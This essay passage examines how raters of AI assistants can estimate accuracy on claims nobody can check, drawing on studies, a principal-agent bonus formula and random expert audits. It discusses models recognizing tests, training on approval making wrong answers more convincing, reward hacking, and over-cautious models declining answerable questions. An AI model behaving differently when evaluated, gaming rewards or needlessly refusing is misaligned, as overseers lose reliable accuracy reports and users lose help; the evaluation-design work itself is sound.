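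A scheme that rewards assistants for agreeing with each other can penalize the only one with the relevant evidence. If a patient asks whether she can take new tablets with her current medication, five assistants might say that the combination is common and usually safe with monitoring, which is true in general. A sixth, with access to her latest blood test, might tell her not to take the new tablets until she has spoken to her doctor.

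A different answer would help her most: "Only with blood tests to monitor your potassium. Ask your doctor or pharmacist when yours is due." She can act on that even if she can't judge the risk herself. A pharmacist grading the answer for a public rating could also check all of it without seeing her records.

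## Whether accuracy on checkable claims predicts accuracy on the rest

Someone who reads that 97 percent of an assistant's checkable claims are true will probably infer that the claims people can't check are likely to be true too, and trust them.

A rating of overall accuracy depends heavily on inferring the accuracy of unchecked claims from that of checked ones. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 claims, and the rater can check 6,000 of them and finds 180 false, an error rate of 3 percent. If the other 4,000 are all true, the overall error rate is 1.8 percent. If they are all false, it is 41.8 percent. The overall rate could be anywhere in between, so a reader who takes it to be 3 percent is assuming that the unchecked claims have the same error rate as the checked ones.

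An assistant's accuracy on checkable claims might not predict its accuracy on the rest. The assistant may produce the two kinds of claim in different ways, or take less care with claims that nobody can check. The checked claims may be easier or cover different subjects. The developer may also have trained the assistant in a way that improved its accuracy on the checked claims but not on the others.

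People seem to generalize about AI too readily. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 judgements in which people saw a model's answer to one question and then predicted how it would do on another. For most random pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change people's expectations. But where mistakes had serious consequences, a short interaction made people overconfident about the largest models.

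As a result, a better model can produce worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is never worse than the first. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of calculus, and so get more wrong answers than a user who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

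### One model, but not always one process

Models don't reliably give the same fact when only the form of the question changes, so accuracy on checkable claims may not predict accuracy on the rest. The best reason to think it does is that the same model writes both kinds of claim, and if it has learned to get facts right, that skill should show in both.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 small open models 3,000 factual questions one at a time. They then combined the questions into 600 longer ones, each asking for five facts on a single topic. Almost every model was right both times or wrong both times on 73 to 78 percent of the facts. That is better than chance, since two unrelated sets of answers, each 40 percent right, would match 52 percent of the time.

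However, most of the matches were facts that the model got wrong both times. Suppose, using figures typical of the study, that a model gets 45 percent of the facts right when asked about them separately and 38 percent right in long answers, and that the two results match for 75 percent of the facts. The model is then right both times on 29 percent of the facts, so it repeats only 64 percent of its right answers (29/45) in the long answers.

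Accuracy also fell from 51 percent for the first fact requested to 30 percent for the fifth. After four right answers in a row, the fifth was right 57 percent of the time, which Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute to momentum. A simpler explanation is that a run of right answers may just mean the topic was familiar, since half the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed.

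*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) also found that the share of supported claims falls as answers get longer. The amount of text already written wasn't the cause, because new answers were just as accurate after a long text as after a short one. Perhaps models state the facts they know best first. Whatever the cause, a score from short questions will probably overstate the accuracy of the later parts of a long answer.

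All these facts were checkable, and current assistants are much better than the models in the first study. Still, if accuracy on one way of asking for a date doesn't perfectly predict accuracy on another, accuracy on dates is unlikely to perfectly predict accuracy on legal advice.

### Can the assistant tell when it is being tested?

An assistant that recognizes a test might be more careful in it than in ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 records of conversations and tasks came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). One of the questions they used was whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone.

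Each model's score is how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

This is evidence that models can recognize tests when asked. Li and colleagues leave open whether models do so unprompted or change their answers as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several ways of measuring test awareness in 37 open models, and only one of 15 correlations between these measures was statistically significant. A model that is good at spotting tests may therefore behave no differently in them.

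A model that can recognize a test may still be unable to recognize a claim that nobody can check. But it could treat checkable and uncheckable claims differently without recognizing either, if its developer rewarded correct answers where software could check them and human approval everywhere else. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on approval made wrong answers more convincing, which suggests that the same could happen to false claims that nobody can check.

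A rater could test whether accuracy on checkable claims predicts accuracy on the rest by asking questions that seem uncheckable but that the rater can check. For example, it could ask about a dispute whose outcome is in an unpublished file it holds. If the assistant makes many more errors on these questions than on public facts of similar difficulty, readers shouldn't assume its score applies to claims that nobody can check.

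### Are the checked claims a fair sample?

Checkable claims are probably easier for an assistant to get right than the rest. A claim is usually checkable because somebody has published the answer, and that publication may have been in the model's training text or may turn up in its searches. A claim about an individual's lease or a company's private plans has neither advantage.

However, experts can check many of the claims that users cannot. Interactions between common drugs are well documented, for example, so an assistant may be as accurate about them as about the height of Everest. Accuracy on claims that users can check is therefore more likely to predict accuracy on claims that only experts can check than on claims that nobody can.

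Raters can also bias the sample in the other direction by choosing hard questions, as AA-Omniscience does. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that a model they class as reliable will be reliable on other questions or at other difficulty levels. Different models led in different subjects on their test, so a model's good score in law is weak evidence of its accuracy in medicine.

Users can't easily correct for difficulty, because what is hard for a person may be easy for a model, and the reverse. A user who sees a model solve a seemingly hard problem may wrongly expect it to solve one that seems easier. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the results of thousands of models to estimate how hard each question in six tests was for a model. These estimates had little or no positive correlation with most human measures of difficulty.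 On one set of maths problems, those with more steps tended to be harder for models (a correlation of 0.49), but on another the number of steps was almost unrelated to difficulty (−0.08).

If the checked sample has too many claims about history and too few about law, the rater can give the legal claims more weight. But weighting can't provide an error rate for a kind of claim that nobody has checked.

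### What carries over from training

Training an assistant to do well on checked claims could also make it more accurate on unchecked ones. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to answer factual questions correctly and to admit when they didn't know the answer. The table shows results for one of them, Qwen3-4B. The first two rows give shares of questions, and the last two give claims per answer, calculated from the published averages.

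| Test | Right before | Right after | Wrong or unsupported before | Wrong or unsupported after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answers | 34% | 45% | 66% | 29% |
| SimpleQA, short answers | 3% | 2% | 71% | 13% |
| FActScore, biographies | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| LongFact, long answers | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

The training included other questions from TriviaQA but none from SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, the model gave far fewer wrong answers but no more right ones, so its caution carried over but it didn't gain any knowledge. On LongFact, accuracy rose, but each answer had about six fewer supported claims.

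Wang and colleagues conclude that caution learned on short questions carried over to long answers. That may be right, but they also trained the models on long answers, so the caution could have come from that training instead. *LoVeC* (2025) reports encouraging signs that training models to state their confidence in long answers carries over to short ones.

Models trained to be cautious can also be too cautious in new settings. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that other researchers had trained to abstain, in a setting that differed from their training. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly declined 89 percent of unanswerable questions, compared with 36 percent before that training. But it also declined 395 questions that had answers. The original model had answered 43 percent of those correctly, so about 170 right answers were lost.

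Whether training on easy problems helps with hard ones seems to depend on the training method. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each test into ten levels of difficulty and trained models on example answers from one level at a time. The models improved most on neighbouring levels. On levels far from the one they had trained on, they sometimes did worse than before training.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Training on simpler versions of a task helped with harder versions under every method except plain training on example answers, the method Kordi and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, worked best. Training carried over less well when the same procedure appeared in a different format.

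These experiments involved reasoning, where a model can learn a procedure and reuse it. A model can't work out facts such as birthdays with a procedure, so the good habits it learns when trained for a rating, such as abstaining when unsure, are more likely to carry over to other claims than the knowledge it gains.

A rater could measure how much improvement carries over from one subject to another by announcing some test subjects and keeping others secret. If an assistant's error rate fell from 10 to 5 percent in the announced subjects but only from 10 to 9 percent in the secret ones, about a fifth of the improvement would have carried over.

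### When rewards for one task harm another

Rewarding accuracy on checked claims could make unchecked claims less accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills well but miss curiosity and creative thinking. If these compete with basic skills for a teacher's time, a bonus for test scores will draw effort away from them.

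In their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task (1) and an unmeasured one (2), and the employer pays a bonus of α per unit of measured output. When the worker puts some effort into both, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

- B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly extra effort on each task becomes more costly to the worker.
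- C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other.
- r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of chance in the measurement.

C₁₂ matters most here. If the measurement is perfect, σ² is zero and the bottom of the fraction is 1. If B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are also 1, the best bonus is 1 when the tasks don't affect each other (C₁₂ = 0). It falls to 0.5 when they compete with a C₁₂ of 0.5, and rises to 1.5 when they help each other with a C₁₂ of −0.5. If C₁₂ is 0.5 and the unmeasured task is three times as valuable as the measured one, the formula gives −0.5, so the employer shouldn't pay any bonus for the measured task.

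In the most extreme case, the measured and unmeasured tasks draw on the same effort, and the unmeasured one is essential. A homeowner can easily see whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much care went into the work. If the contract included a bonus for speed, the builder would put all their effort into speed, so the best contract is a fixed fee. This assumes that the builder will do some careful work without a bonus.

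An AI developer's reward for a good rating is the business it brings. Work on checkable claims competes with work on the rest when both need the same scarce people. A pharmacist who spends a month writing answers to exam-style questions can't spend it reviewing advice to individual patients. A rich developer can hire more pharmacists, but perhaps not before the next launch. Some improvements help with both kinds of work, such as a search tool that ignores outdated pages.

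*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at declining unanswerable questions, even in maths and science, the subjects they had trained on. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that such training could cut refusals by more than 80 percent. When a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable, the models largely recovered the ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement extended to factual questions.

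*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the economic result to the model instead of the company, treating the model as the worker. The comparison is looser because a model doesn't have a limited number of working hours, but training still strengthens whatever the reward measures.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different workers. Similarly, a developer could give a separate team a fixed budget for the claims the rating leaves out. A rater can't require this, but it can reduce the problem by having experts check some of those claims.

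### Random audits by experts

Suppose an AI assistant's developer gains 1 unit from an unsupported claim, perhaps because users like confident answers, but loses 50 if the claim is exposed. On average, the developer loses from such claims once the chance of exposure is above 1/50, or 2 percent. The developer can make this calculation when deciding how much to spend on preventing unsupported claims, though the assistant itself doesn't make it.

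If the rater picks claims at random and its experts recognize every unsupported one, it has to audit just over 2 percent of all claims. If the experts miss half, it has to audit just over 4 percent. In general, with a gain g, a cost of exposure h, and experts who recognize a share s of the unsupported claims, the share to audit must be greater than

g / (s × h)

| Share of unsupported claims that experts recognize | Share of claims to audit |
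|---|---|
| 100% | more than 2% |
| 50% | more than 4% |
| 10% | more than 20% |
| 2% or less | no rate is high enough |

Experts may also reject claims that are well supported. If they reject half of the unsupported claims and a tenth of the supported ones, supporting a claim lowers its risk of rejection in an audit by only 40 percentage points. The rater then has to audit more than 1 / (0.4 × 50), or 5 percent, of claims to make support worthwhile for the company.

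If no expert can tell supported claims from unsupported ones, experts will reject the same share of each. The company then gains no advantage by supporting its claims, however many the rater audits. More audits would only discourage the assistant from saying anything on the subject, true or false.

Even a 4 percent audit would be impossible for a popular assistant, since experts would have to check 400,000 claims a day if it makes 10 million. But the rater can have them check a random sample of 1,000 and publish the estimated error rate. Each unsupported claim in the sample then represents about 10,000 in total, and the company's loss depends on how customers react to the rate, not on the share of claims audited. If the developer allows it, the sample should come from past conversations, because the assistant couldn't have known which answers experts would later read.

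### What a rater could say about unchecked claims

An expert audit can narrow the range of possible error rates. In the opening example, the rater checked 6,000 of 10,000 claims and found 180 false, which left a range of 1.8 to 41.8 percent. Suppose experts examine a random 400 of the other 4,000 claims. They settle 300, of which 27 are false, and can't decide on the remaining 100.

If the sample is typical, about 270 of the 4,000 claims that the rater could not check are false, and no one can settle about 1,000 others. The error rate across all claims, including those the rater checked, is then between 4.5 and 14.5 percent, before allowing for sampling error. Among the claims that only experts could settle, 9 percent were false, compared with 3 percent of those the rater could check itself, so the lower rate would have been a poor predictor of the higher one.

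The published result might read: "In March, we took a random sample of answers to users' questions about medicines and renting, with search switched on. We checked 60 percent of the claims ourselves, and 3 percent of those were false. Pharmacists and housing lawyers examined a random tenth of the rest. They could settle three-quarters of these, and 9 percent of the claims they settled were false. We have no estimate for claims they couldn't settle, which were mostly predictions about individual cases. We did not test answers about tax."

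The last two sentences should appear next to the score, because readers who expect an AI that does well in one subject to do well in others will otherwise apply the score to tax. A table of results by subject should leave the entry for tax blank instead of filling it with the assistant's average.
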